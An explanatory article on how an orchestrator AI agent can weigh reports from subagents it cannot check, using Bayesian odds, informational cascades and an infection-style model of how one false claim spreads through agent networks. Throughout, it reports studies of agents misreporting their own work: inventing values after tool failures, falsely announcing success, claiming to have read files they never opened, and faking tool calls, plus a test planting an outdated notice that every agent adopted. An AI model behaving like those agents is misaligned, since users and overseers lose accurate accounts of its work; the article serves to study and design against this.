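# How an orchestrator agent should weigh reports from subagents it cannot check

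## What is an orchestrator, and why can it not check everything its subagents say?

An orchestrator is an AI agent that splits a task into parts, hands them to other agents, called subagents, and builds its answer from what they send back. An agent here is a large language model connected to software that lets it search the web, open files or run code. It reads the result of each action and chooses its next step. Orchestrators are common in programming tools. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, listed seven such tools that support subagents, including products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral.

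An orchestrator normally receives a subagent's conclusions without the work behind them. Some of those conclusions will be wrong or unsupported. The orchestrator has to decide how far to rely on each one, and errors in those decisions lead to errors in its answer.

### From brief to report

The exchange begins with a brief. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the orchestrator writes the brief as a block of text, and according to Anthropic's documentation that text is the only content it passes on. If the orchestrator leaves out a file path, an error message or an earlier decision, the subagent starts without it. (The exception is a "fork", a subagent that begins with a copy of the whole conversation.)

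The subagent then works in its own context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. It might read forty files and run a dozen searches, but only its final message, the report, goes back to the orchestrator. OpenAI's agent service similarly gives each subagent a separate context and has a main agent combine the results.

Designers want the orchestrator not to see most of its subagents' material. Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, argues that everything in the orchestrator's context competes for its attention, so a subagent is useful mainly because it keeps material out of that context. Garg presents this as exploratory work based on a single incident, but the reasoning is persuasive, because an orchestrator that read everything its subagents handled would gain little from delegating except time.

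The software between the agents adds faults of its own. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, in earlier versions of Claude Code a subagent that stopped on a server error could return the error text as though it were a finding, and the orchestrator sometimes reported results for a background subagent that was still running. Anthropic has since fixed both. OpenAI cautions developers in its documentation that a completed "wait" action does not mean that the subagent finished its task.

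### Star, chain and open discussion

All the reports go to one agent, so a diagram of the system looks like a star. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a centralized system. The paper compares it with independent agents whose outputs are joined at the end, decentralized systems in which every agent exchanges messages with every other, and hybrids that add some peer messages to a star. An orchestrator with five subagents has five links, while five agents that all message each other have ten.

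In a chain, each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives the example of one subagent that designs a feature, another that implements it and another that tests it. In a pure chain, the tester knows about the design only from what the implementer passes on. Claude Code reduces this dependence because each subagent returns its result to the orchestrator, which passes the relevant parts to the next one.

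Open discussion has no central agent. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a swarm, in which the agents divide the work and assemble the result among themselves, sending frequent messages in all directions.

The arrangement determines which agents can notice a bad report. In a star, only the orchestrator sees all the reports, so it alone can notice that two of them conflict. Reid and colleagues point out that the subagents generally have no view of the full task. In open discussion any agent can object, but an agent may also see a mistaken answer before it has finished its own work. The arrangement also affects how fast a false claim spreads, which *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models for stars, chains and meshes. Some real products are hybrids, such as recent versions of Claude Code, which let some subagents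 send messages to one another.

### A revenue figure that appears in no filing

Suppose an orchestrator has to write a report on a manufacturing company. It sends out five subagents to cover the company's finances, products, competitors, lawsuits and management. Four return sound reports. The finance subagent says that it read the latest annual report and that revenue is given there as $412 million. It also says that it found no later correction to the accounts, and that revenue grew by 9 percent, so the company is gaining market share. But the $412 million figure does not appear in any of the company's filings.

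This can happen without anyone intending it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) studied what agents do when a tool fails to return the value they need. In 10 to 25 percent of cases, depending on the prompt, they asserted a value anyway or invented a reason for withholding one. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool returned an explicit error, which agents reported honestly when they received one. So the finance subagent may have requested the annual report, received an empty page with no error message, and made up the figure. *MCAIR* (2026) describes other ways this can happen, such as an agent that cannot open a required file, quietly uses a substitute source, and reports the task as complete. The $412 million could be an outdated number from a news article.

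A claim is a single statement in a report that can be true or false on its own. A claim is unfounded if the subagent had no adequate evidence for it, even if it turns out to be true. A lucky guess is therefore unfounded, and accepting one teaches the orchestrator nothing about how to treat the next one.

### Four kinds of claim and what each check needs

The finance report contains four kinds of claim: what the subagent did, what a source contains, what the subagent inferred, and what it failed to find. A grounded check tests a claim against the original problem, source or environment. A blind check uses only the report, so it can catch a sum that doesn't add up but is unlikely to catch an invented figure of a plausible size.

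"I read the annual report" is a claim about the subagent's own actions, like "all tests pass" in a programming task. Checking it requires a log of the actions or a look at the state they left behind. In a test from *AgentDecept* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clean up a Gmail account. It used up its quota of queries and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls this kind of mismatch "false success". On AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps where a database shows what really happened, false success made up 75.8 percent of the failures among systems that explicitly announce completion, though this figure doesn't measure how often agents fail. Language models acting as judges took confident closing language as evidence that the agent had completed the task, even though such language was common in failed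 runs. Looking at the database is therefore a better check for an orchestrator than reading the report more closely.

The claim "The annual report gives revenue of $412 million" can be wrong because the report doesn't exist or because it doesn't contain that figure. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes these errors. It reports that 3 to 13 percent of cited web addresses were invented, and that an earlier benchmark, which tested only whether the cited page supported the claim, found accuracies from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. A full check therefore requires opening the document and finding the passage. Comparing the claim with another agent's notes is a weaker check. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), annotators compared sentences in a finished research report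 with the plan, the short notes from researcher subagents and a list of verified addresses. This can identify the agent that introduced an error, but a sentence may match a note that is itself wrong.

The claim about market share is an inference, so checking it means checking both the premises and whether the conclusion follows from them. Here it does not follow, even if the revenue figure is right, because growth of 9 percent means a larger share only if the market grew by less, and the subagent reported nothing about the market. Opening the annual report would not reveal this problem. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed searches, accordingly lists unsupported answers and reliance on unverified sources as separate causes of failure.

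To check the remaining claim, "I found no later correction to the accounts", the orchestrator needs to establish where the subagent looked, whether those searches worked, and whether a correction would have been in those places if one existed. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) accepts absence as a negative answer only when the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question, so a complete set of filings for the wrong year does not count. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) distinguishes a lookup that succeeded and matched nothing from one that failed, such as a database query that timed out. Reports often leave out this distinction. *GroundEval* (2026), a test for agents, accepts a correct "no" only if the agent searched the places where the missing item should have been.

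Subagents often don't say that their search may be incomplete. *MExAS* (2026) examined the final messages of 300 runs in which agents had to search a large collection exhaustively. In 184 of the 200 runs with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the final message gave no hint that the search might be incomplete. Claude Opus 5.5 acknowledged this possibility in 72 of its 100 runs. An orchestrator should not assume that a search was thorough just because the subagent mentioned no gaps.

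### Why a direct check may be out of reach

The orchestrator could settle the revenue figure by opening the filing, but it could not check every claim this way. If each of the five reports contains forty claims, there are two hundred to trace, and nothing in the wording of the $412 million claim suggests starting there. Checking them all would mean redoing the task, in a system that already has high overhead. Kim and colleagues measured a coordination overhead of 285 percent over a single agent for centralized systems, compared with 58 percent for independent agents that never communicate.

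Checking every report would also crowd the orchestrator's context. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) analysed 600 records of research agents and found that an agent that turned up four times as many sources carried only about 2.3 times as many forward. The chance that an agent ever used a given source fell as its context filled. An orchestrator that pulled in the raw material behind every report would therefore make worse use of all of it. Orchestrators often do not try to do this. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation of Claude Opus 5, quoted in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

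Even a quick check needs a starting point, and summaries tend to drop it. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, when one agent paraphrases another, the first things lost are source links, qualifiers and open questions. An orchestrator needs these to know where to look and how much doubt to keep. One writer has tried to measure the loss. When a search returned a single result, the agent mentioned it in its next turn about 57 percent of the time. He treats this as the survival rate of a finding at each level of a system, which is a stretch, because the measurement covers only search results and an agent that ignores a useless result has lost nothing. Context also gets lost in the briefs an orchestrator sends out. He estimates that about one brief in sixteen produces work that misses what the orchestrator asked for, and considers that figure more likely too high than too low.

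Much of the lost context still exists. Claude Code stores each subagent's transcript in a file, for 30 days by default, and the orchestrator can resume many subagents to ask follow-up questions. It cannot resume Explore and Plan, the built-in research subagents, because they run once and end. A follow-up answer can supply a missing detail, such as a page number, but it is a second report from the same agent and not a grounded check.

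Sometimes the orchestrator has no access to the source. A developer may connect one subagent to a subscription database but not the orchestrator, or a web page may change after the subagent reads it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which a listener agent makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it cannot observe. Four scouts report on overlapping parts of that world, and one of them returns false reports at a fixed rate. The listener gets no warning of this and can check the reports only by comparing them where they overlap. A shared file system can remove some of the problem. In OpenAI's service, an orchestrator and its subagents share one, so the orchestrator can check claims about files.

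Even when an orchestrator can read the source, it may lack the expertise to judge it. Whether the company should have counted a payment as revenue this year or next is an accounting question, and the orchestrator may have delegated the finances because a specialist handles them better. Competence in one part of a report is also a poor guide to competence in the rest. Reid and colleagues describe agents' abilities as "spiky", citing an agent that summarises market trends flawlessly but cannot read graphs reliably. If the $412 million came from a misread chart, an excellent paragraph on trends beside it would make the wrong figure more convincing.

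Finally, some claims have no ground truth that anyone could consult today, such as whether a new product will raise next year's revenue or whether the management is good. Formal mathematics is at the other extreme. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers that produced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, and a grader checked what they submitted, so the lead did not have to take a helper's word that a statement was proved. But no such check covered the notes that agents left in the shared database, and a company report consists almost entirely of material like those notes.

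### Four ways of combining reports

When an orchestrator cannot check a report directly, it can still compare reports or ask for more. In voting, it asks several subagents the same question and takes the answer that most of them give. In debate, subagents read and criticise one another's answers, usually over several rounds, before the orchestrator accepts a final one. The orchestrator can also weight reports by the subagents' stated confidence or past record. In independent re-derivation, another agent works out the result again from the original problem or source, without seeing the first answer.

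## How far should a single report change the orchestrator's belief?

Before an orchestrator compares reports, it needs some idea of what one report is worth on its own. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief when evidence arrives, is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50 percent means odds of 1 and a probability of 80 percent means odds of 4. The rule is:

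*odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the subagent would send this report if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would send the same report if the claim were false. A ratio of 1 leaves the orchestrator's belief unchanged.

### What "tests pass" is worth

Suppose a subagent has tried to fix a bug, and the orchestrator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the program's tests now pass. The subagent reports "tests pass", which it does 98 percent of the time when they pass and 60 percent of the time when they don't. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.60, or about 1.63, so the odds rise from 1 to 1.63 and the orchestrator's belief rises from 50 percent to only 62 percent.

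Now suppose the report has to include the log that the test program printed. The subagent still delivers one in 98 percent of successes, but it would fake a convincing log in only 5 percent of failures. The ratio becomes 0.98 / 0.05, or 19.6, and belief rises to 95 percent. (This ratio covers the whole report. Multiplying it by 1.63 would count the same evidence twice, because an agent that fakes a log will also write the sentence that goes with it.)

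The improvement comes entirely from the denominator, which is the rate of false reports. The numerator can't exceed 1, so the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by that rate. If the rate is 60 percent, the ratio can't exceed 1.67, even if the subagent reports every real success. A report is informative only if the subagent would probably have said something else if the claim were false.

A report of failure from the same subagent should change the orchestrator's belief much more. The subagent reports "tests fail" in 40 percent of cases where they do fail and 2 percent of cases where they pass, a ratio of 20, so this report raises the orchestrator's confidence that the tests fail from 50 percent to 95 percent. The result also depends on the orchestrator's initial belief. If it had given the fix only a 10 percent chance of passing, the bare "tests pass" would raise that to 15 percent, and the log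 would raise it to 69 percent.

Some agents send reports with a likelihood ratio of 1. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* counted what several agent designs wrote in the status field at the end of AppWorld tasks. Two of them, running on older models such as GPT-4o, wrote "success" 2,602 times and never wrote "fail", so the status showed only that the run had ended. In customer-service tasks with newer models, the share of failed runs that ended in a clear claim of success ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. Those rates cap the likelihood ratio at 7.7 for GPT-5.2 and 1.3 for Qwen3. An orchestrator starting from even odds could therefore raise its belief in "your refund has been processed" to at most 88 percent if GPT-5.2 reported it and 56 percent if Qwen3 did.

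### Reports that seek approval and reports that inform

A subagent may say "tests pass" when they fail because saying so helps get its work accepted. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) distinguishes language that coordinates action from language that coordinates understanding. A report written to get approval succeeds when the orchestrator accepts it, while one written to inform succeeds when it matches the facts and the reader can check that it does.

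A true report and one written only to win approval can be word for word the same. In Lumbroso's example, an agent reports that it resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. This could be a true account or a line written to head off further questions. It helps if the agent gives a reason that would have been different in other circumstances, such as "because the older one still referenced the removed endpoint", since someone can open the older version and look for the endpoint. In Bayesian terms, a report written only to win approval is about equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

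An agent can invent a reason as easily as a result, and an explanation that persuades without giving the reader anything to check can make matters worse. Lumbroso cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. He proposes asking the agent to state what condition would have reversed each important choice, then changing that condition in the original brief and running the agent again to see whether the choice changes. He supports this with argument and cases from his own projects, which he doesn't present as controlled evidence.

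Agents may report more honestly when the recipient can check their claims. In the customer-service tasks, false claims of success made up 45 percent of failures in airline and 48 percent in retail, where only the agent could change the records. The share was 3 percent in telecom, where the simulated customer could independently check the system's state. But telecom is only one domain, with 15 false claims, and it may differ from airline and retail in other ways.

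### Values that no tool returned

Researchers measure how often agents report things without a basis by making a tool fail and seeing what the agent says next. These experiments directly estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* did this with 1,024 questions about fictional company systems, such as the balance of a particular account. Only a tool could supply the answers. The test software forced the agent to call the tool, and every call returned something unusable. A second model then sorted the responses into four groups: honest reports of the failure, refusals that gave a false reason (such as a nonexistent policy), values with a warning, and values without one. The main results cover 688 of the questions and one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the prompt told the model to base its answer on the value from the tool, 14.1 percent of responses were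 dishonest, meaning that they stated a value without a warning or gave a false reason for not giving one.

That average combines two different situations. When the tool returned an error status, none of the model's 172 responses was dishonest. When the status was "ok" but the value was missing or useless, the dishonesty rate ranged from 3.5 percent for tool output that broke off before the value to 45.3 percent for output with a redaction mark in its place. Only one of the model's 5,111 responses gave a value with a warning, so an orchestrator can't infer from the absence of a warning that a value is sound.

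In longer tasks, agents sometimes fabricate answers even after a declared failure. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and injected nine types of fault. Over 2,100 runs with faults, the agents reached the correct answer in 45.6 percent, failed honestly in 37.1 percent and asserted a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3 percent. When the operating system denied access to a file, 78.1 percent of runs ended in honest failure, but 15.3 percent still ended in fabrication. An orchestrator therefore shouldn't conclude from the zero in the first experiment that declared failures are harmless.

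The worst fault was a response that contained part of the data and looked complete, which led to fabrication in 38.3 percent of runs. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750, because it had added up only the half of the rows that the tool returned. Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for accepting faulty data at first contact and building on it. In 91 percent of the runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once. Truncation was nearly harmless in the other experiment because the value was visibly missing, whereas nothing in this response showed that half the rows were gone.

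Commercial services can fail silently even when no experimenter has introduced a fault. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a people-search service that returned 28,417 records for the job level "vp" and none for "vice_president", with no error in either case. It also ignored a company-size filter in the wrong format and returned 160,884 records as if the filter had worked. When agents met such failures, they noticed in 12 percent of cases and repaired none. In 41 percent they told the user that nothing existed, and in 12 percent they invented a figure. Some of the researchers work for Monid, whose platform the study used to reach these services, but they have published the individual calls. A subagent that reports "I found no later correction to the accounts" could likewise have run a search that failed silently.

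These rates can be applied to the $412 million revenue figure. Suppose that nine times in ten the tool returns the filing and the subagent passes on the figure. The rest of the time the tool fails, and in 14 percent of those failures the subagent supplies a number anyway. The odds that a reported figure came from the filing are then 9 / 0.14, or about 64 to 1, a probability of 98 percent. That is good enough for many purposes, but about three in two hundred such claims would have no basis.

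### How much a passed self-check adds

Subagents can look for such errors before they report, and nearly all do. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten models working as terminal agents, which carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Each model attempted each of 89 tasks three times. Language models, by a majority vote of three, located the first complete solution in each run, called the candidate, and labelled what the agent's first round of checks on it showed. The researchers then rebuilt the candidate in a fresh environment and graded it with the official test, which the agent never saw.

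| Measure | Definition | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Verification trigger rate | Of runs with a complete candidate, the share in which the agent then checked it | 99.53% |
| Verification outcome rate | Of attempted checks, the share that gave a usable result | 99.36% |
| Error detection rate | Of incorrect candidates, the share in which the check exposed an error | 61.43% |
| Error-signal precision | Of candidates in which the check exposed an error, the share that were incorrect | 92.65% |
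| Correct pass rate | Of correct candidates, the share in which the check exposed no error | 90.25% |
| Verification pass reliability | Of candidates in which the check exposed no error, the share that were correct | 51.52% |
| Repair success rate | Of incorrect candidates in which the check exposed an error, the share that the agent turned into a correct final solution | 49.36% |

The first row means that an orchestrator learns almost nothing from "I checked my work", since agents check good and bad solutions alike. It learns more from the result of the check, but a pass was right only about half the time.

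That half follows from Bayes' rule. Correct candidates passed 90 percent of the time and incorrect ones about 39 percent of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.3. Only 32 percent of all candidates were correct, so a pass raised the probability to about 52 percent. From even odds, the same pass would have raised it to 70 percent. An orchestrator applying these results to other tasks should therefore keep the ratio but use its own starting odds.

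A pass from GPT-5.5 was right 64 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-5.5's passes were more reliable because its solutions were more often correct in the first place. But the smaller model's checks were more diagnostic, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.1 against 1.8, because they caught 70 percent of its errors while GPT-5.5's caught 50 percent. Perhaps a stronger model's remaining mistakes are harder to find.

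These figures describe the first check, before any repair. After the agents had fixed what they could, 57 percent of final solutions were correct on average, so a report at the end of a run deserves somewhat more belief than one from the first check. Luo and colleagues also had a stronger model check and repair a weaker model's candidate solutions, then trained the weaker model on the successful examples. This raised the weaker model's success rate by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model.

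### What a report should contain

A good report contains things that would have been hard to produce if the claim were false. For a claim about a source, that means the exact passage and its location. A citation alone is weaker because a source can be relevant to a claim without supporting it, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out. A paraphrase is also weaker. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* describes a test in which a model was asked to sign off on a mathematical proof with a faulty step. In some runs, the model restated the step in its correct form and approved the proof. Someone reading those reports would have seen a valid argument, but a verbatim quotation of the step would have shown the fault.

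A report of an action or a calculation should include the raw output: the test log, the error status, the exact query and the number of rows returned. A reader who sees that a query for "vice_president" returned zero results can try another spelling. The row count helps the reader catch a total computed from half a table. That total would match the tool's output, but the reader would see that the query returned 500 rows instead of the expected 1,000.

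A subagent should also report what it did not check. In the same study, Claude Opus 5 reviewed a collection of 240 proofs and reported that it had read 74 of them line by line. It listed how many it had read in each folder and named the 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap. This tells an orchestrator which proofs to send to someone else. The subagent's confidence, given as a percentage, would not identify those proofs even if it were reliable. These details also have to stay with the claim when another agent passes it on, which is the purpose of the record format in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026).

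### Why asking for it is not enough

Asking for a specific status field can make reports much more honest. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* added an instruction to begin each answer with a line reading either "OK" or "FAILED", and the dishonest share fell from 14.1 to 0.87 percent. An instruction to verify the tool's output, without a named way to report failure, only reduced it to 6.5 percent. None of the nine widely used agent frameworks the researchers examined includes instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails, so adding the line would be an easy improvement. Every tool call in the test failed, so these rates don't show how often the line would wrongly read "FAILED" after a good result.

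A subagent can only report a failure it notices. Kaynar and colleagues added a general instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from 15 to 6 percent when file access was denied, but went from 38 to 40 percent when the data was partial.

Agents also misreport things that are plain from their own records. *Quantifying Overclaiming* asked twelve models to review collections of files and say how they had scoped the review. It counted a file as touched if the agent had received even one line unique to it. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, and in 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs the report either claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened 1 of 240 proofs and reported reading them all. Agents touched every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have read everything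 in 409. Even if every complete run had also claimed full coverage, the claim would have been true only 47 percent of the time. The tasks were designed to provoke incomplete reviews, so the rates will be lower in easier work.

Some of the misleading reports contained no false statement. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program, which was true, but it never opened 85 of them. A required field for the scope of the review would not have caught this, because the agent had filled it in.

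In a separate set of 1,200 runs, requiring the main agent to use subagents cut incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81 to 94 percent.

The researchers suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, which would penalise an agent for admitting a gap, but they didn't test this. If they are right, an agent will learn to fill any new field in the report with whatever its graders reward. Raw output is harder to fake than a summary, but agents can still fake it. The paper cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls. The safest log is one that the surrounding software records and attaches, so that the subagent cannot write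 it.

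## How does one unfounded claim come to be treated as fact by a whole system?

Suppose the orchestrator in the company example accepts the $412 million revenue figure and starts a second round of work. It gives the figure to the competitors subagent, which uses it to calculate the company's market share as 14 percent. It also gives the figure to the management subagent, which compares the chief executive's pay with it. The figure now appears in three of the five reports, and their calculations are consistent. It seems much better supported than it did at the start, even though nobody has opened the filing.

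In an error cascade, one false claim spreads because successive agents reuse it as a premise. If most agents come to rely on the claim and keep relying on it, the system has reached a false consensus. Only the first agent has to make a mistake, and the others can all behave sensibly, as economists showed for people in 1992.

### Why sensible people follow a mistaken crowd

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people who arrive one at a time at two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking that A has a 51 percent chance of being better. Each person also has a private tip, which may be wrong, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A arrives first and goes into A.

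The second person can work out the first person's tip from that choice. That tip cancels out her own tip for B, which leaves her with the 51 percent, so she goes into A too. She would have done so whichever tip she had, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All 100 people end up in A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

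If the second person had followed her own tip, the third would have known of two tips for B and one for A. He would have chosen B, and so would everyone after him. Her choice was reasonable for her, but it hid her tip from everyone behind her. Banerjee points out that people who didn't yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices.

An unfounded claim can come to be treated as fact through an informational cascade, a term from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). A cascade begins when a person's action no longer depends on their private information. They would act the same way whether the claim was true or false, so their action has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence, however many others do the same.

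Their basic model shows how often the crowd is wrong. People decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private signal that is right with probability *p*, and anyone who is undecided tosses a coin. If the first two people make the same choice, the third follows them whatever her own signal says, and so does everyone else. If the first two differ, their choices cancel out and the third person starts afresh. In a long queue, the probability of ending up in the wrong cascade is:

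*(1 − p)(2 − p) / 2(1 − p + p²)*

When each person's signal is right 80 percent of the time, the crowd ends up wrong 14 percent of the time. A person who ignored everyone else would be wrong 20 percent of the time, so the crowd is only slightly more reliable than one member acting alone. If eleven people followed their own signals and took a majority vote, they would be wrong only about 1 percent of the time.

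The result depends on people seeing only what others chose. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare this with a queue in which everyone also sees the earlier signals. In that queue, a person who follows the crowd still adds her signal to the common pool, and a long enough run of contrary signals will change people's behaviour. An orchestrator that forwards only conclusions lets its subagents see what others concluded but not why. If it also forwards the evidence, a later agent may notice that ten reports rest on one source.

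Language agents are not ideal reasoners, so these probabilities don't apply to them directly. In one respect their position is worse than the restaurant customer's, because she has a tip of her own, even if she ignores it. The competitors subagent probably knows nothing about the company's revenue except what the brief says, so it is in a cascade as soon as it reads the brief.

### A model of spread between agents

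*From Spark to Fire* models the spread of a false claim among language agents much like the spread of an infection. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states or implies it, or if its conclusion would fail without it. The competitors subagent has therefore adopted the $412 million figure even if its report gives only the market share. An agent that mentions the claim to reject it has not adopted it.

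Each agent has an adoption probability, the chance that it holds the claim in a given round. Two rates change this probability. The transmission rate, β, is the chance that an agent holding the claim passes it to a particular reader in one round. The recovery rate, δ, is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in one round, whether through self-correction, forgetting or an outside check. The rule for each agent is:

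*adoption next round = (1 − δ) × adoption now + (1 − adoption now) × chance of catching the claim this round*

An agent is more likely to adopt the claim when more agents repeat it. If β is 0.2, the orchestrator adopts the claim with probability 0.2 when one subagent reports it, and with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 0.59, when four do. The model treats each repetition as a separate chance of adoption, even if all four subagents got the claim from the same place. This may be a fair description of how agents behave, though it would be a poor way to reason.

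Whether a rare error grows or fades also depends on which agents read which others. The spectral radius, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of the matrix recording these links, is the factor by which exposure multiplies per round in the long run. In a star network with four subagents, the orchestrator's message reaches four readers, and all four report back to it in the next round. Exposure multiplies by four every two rounds, equivalent to doubling each round, so the spectral radius is 2.

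While the error is still rare, adoption multiplies each round by about 1 − δ + β × spectral radius. It grows if this factor is above 1, which is the same as saying that β times the spectral radius exceeds δ. Suppose that δ is 0.3. If β is 0.1, the star's factor is 0.7 + 0.2, or 0.9, and the error dies out. If β is 0.2, the factor is 1.1 and the error grows. The same two rates give different results in other arrangements:

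| Arrangement | Spectral radius | Factor if β = 0.1 | Factor if β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain of any length | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Orchestrator with 4 subagents | 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Orchestrator with 16 subagents | 4 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 agents that all read one another | 4 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

An orchestrator that can safely manage four subagents may have trouble with sixteen equally careful ones, because it receives the same error from more subagents.

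An error can spread at first without taking over. In the star with β = 0.2 and δ = 0.3, the model settles at a 29 percent chance that the orchestrator holds the claim and a 16 percent chance that each subagent does. A false consensus requires a much lower recovery rate.

The researchers gave one of five agents a random codeword and followed it for five rounds, repeating this 20 times for each arrangement. The best-fitting recovery rate, δ, was very low, between 0 and 0.025, while β was 0.67 in a star, 0.92 in a chain and 0.37 when all the agents read one another. But a random codeword is neither true nor false, so no agent had any reason to drop it. The test shows how easily text moves through a system but gives little evidence of how often agents notice mistakes.

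The threshold describes errors that circulate among agents, but an error can also spread down a one-way chain. Such a chain has a spectral radius of 0 because nothing returns to an earlier agent, so the threshold implies that an error cannot grow. Yet the codeword reached 92 percent of the agents. The paper calls the criterion a heuristic, not a "calibrated risk predictor".

### One planted error in six frameworks

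*From Spark to Fire* also tested six widely used software frameworks for building systems of agents. LangChain and MetaGPT ran as chains, LangGraph and CrewAI as stars, and AutoGen and CAMEL as open discussions. Each system had three or four agents. The researchers planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions, then counted how many agents came to rely on it.

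In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up holding the error, and in LangChain an average of 89.2 percent did. The error spread one agent at a time in the chains, but it reached most agents by the second message in LangGraph and all of them by about the third in the open discussions. Several of these systems included an agent assigned to review the work, and it adopted the error too. A reviewer that sees only what the others wrote cannot check it independently, and nothing in the text showed that the notice was out of date.

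These results are close to a worst case because the researchers put the notice in an agent's standing instructions, which language models usually treat as more authoritative than an ordinary message. When they inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message instead, it almost never reached the final product, except in MetaGPT on multi-step logic and calculation problems, where it got through in 46.7 percent of tasks. A false claim evidently spreads more easily if it looks like something the agent has been told to work from, such as a figure in a brief.

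In both star networks, the infection rate was 100 percent when the error started with the central agent. When it started with a worker, the rate was 15.9 percent in CrewAI and 9.7 percent in LangGraph.

That difference is larger than the model predicts. In the model with three workers, an error that starts at the centre has only about 1.7 times the early effect of one that starts at the edge, but the measured rates differed by factors of 6 and 10. One possible reason is that the model uses the same transmission rate in both directions, whereas workers may accept a claim from a manager's brief much more readily than a manager accepts one from a worker's report.

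### The orchestrator as the gate

In a pure star, subagents communicate only through the orchestrator, so one subagent's error can reach the others only if the orchestrator passes it on. Suppose the orchestrator accepts and passes on 10 percent of the false claims in reports, and subagents accept 95 percent of what they read in a brief. Each of the other subagents then has a 9.5 percent chance of accepting a given false claim. Halving the orchestrator's acceptance rate for false claims halves that risk for all of them, while making one subagent more sceptical protects only that subagent.

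An orchestrator can also make a claim look better supported by passing it on without its source. Suppose the finance subagent reports revenue of $412 million, and the orchestrator tells another subagent, "Revenue is $412 million; estimate the company's market share." The second subagent might have questioned a figure attributed to one source, but this one comes as part of its task, with the orchestrator's authority and no added evidence. An orchestrator should therefore have more support for a claim before putting it in a brief than before recording it in its own notes.

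The orchestrator should also keep track of what it put in its briefs. When the competitors subagent returns a report that uses the $412 million figure from its brief, the report adds no evidence for the figure, because the subagent would have used it whether it was right or wrong. The orchestrator can detect this repetition without access to any source by searching its earlier briefs for the claim.

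The low infection rates for errors that start with a worker offer limited reassurance because they measure only how far an error spread. Many orchestrators send out subagents once and then write the answer. The other subagents never see the error in such a system, but if the orchestrator believes it, the user will read it. If the work continues, an accepted error becomes harder to remove as more work depends on it, which affects when to check ("Which claims should be checked first when checking is expensive?").

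### How a claim loses its "unverified" label

An orchestrator can be careful with a doubtful claim only if it knows the claim is doubtful. Often the subagent had doubts, but the report's format had no place to record them. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is normal in software that connects agents. A search tool needs one query and a form needs one value in each field, so an agent has to choose one option even when it is torn between several. If the finance subagent hesitated between $412 million and $389 million, its report still contains only "revenue: 412", just as it would if the subagent had been certain.

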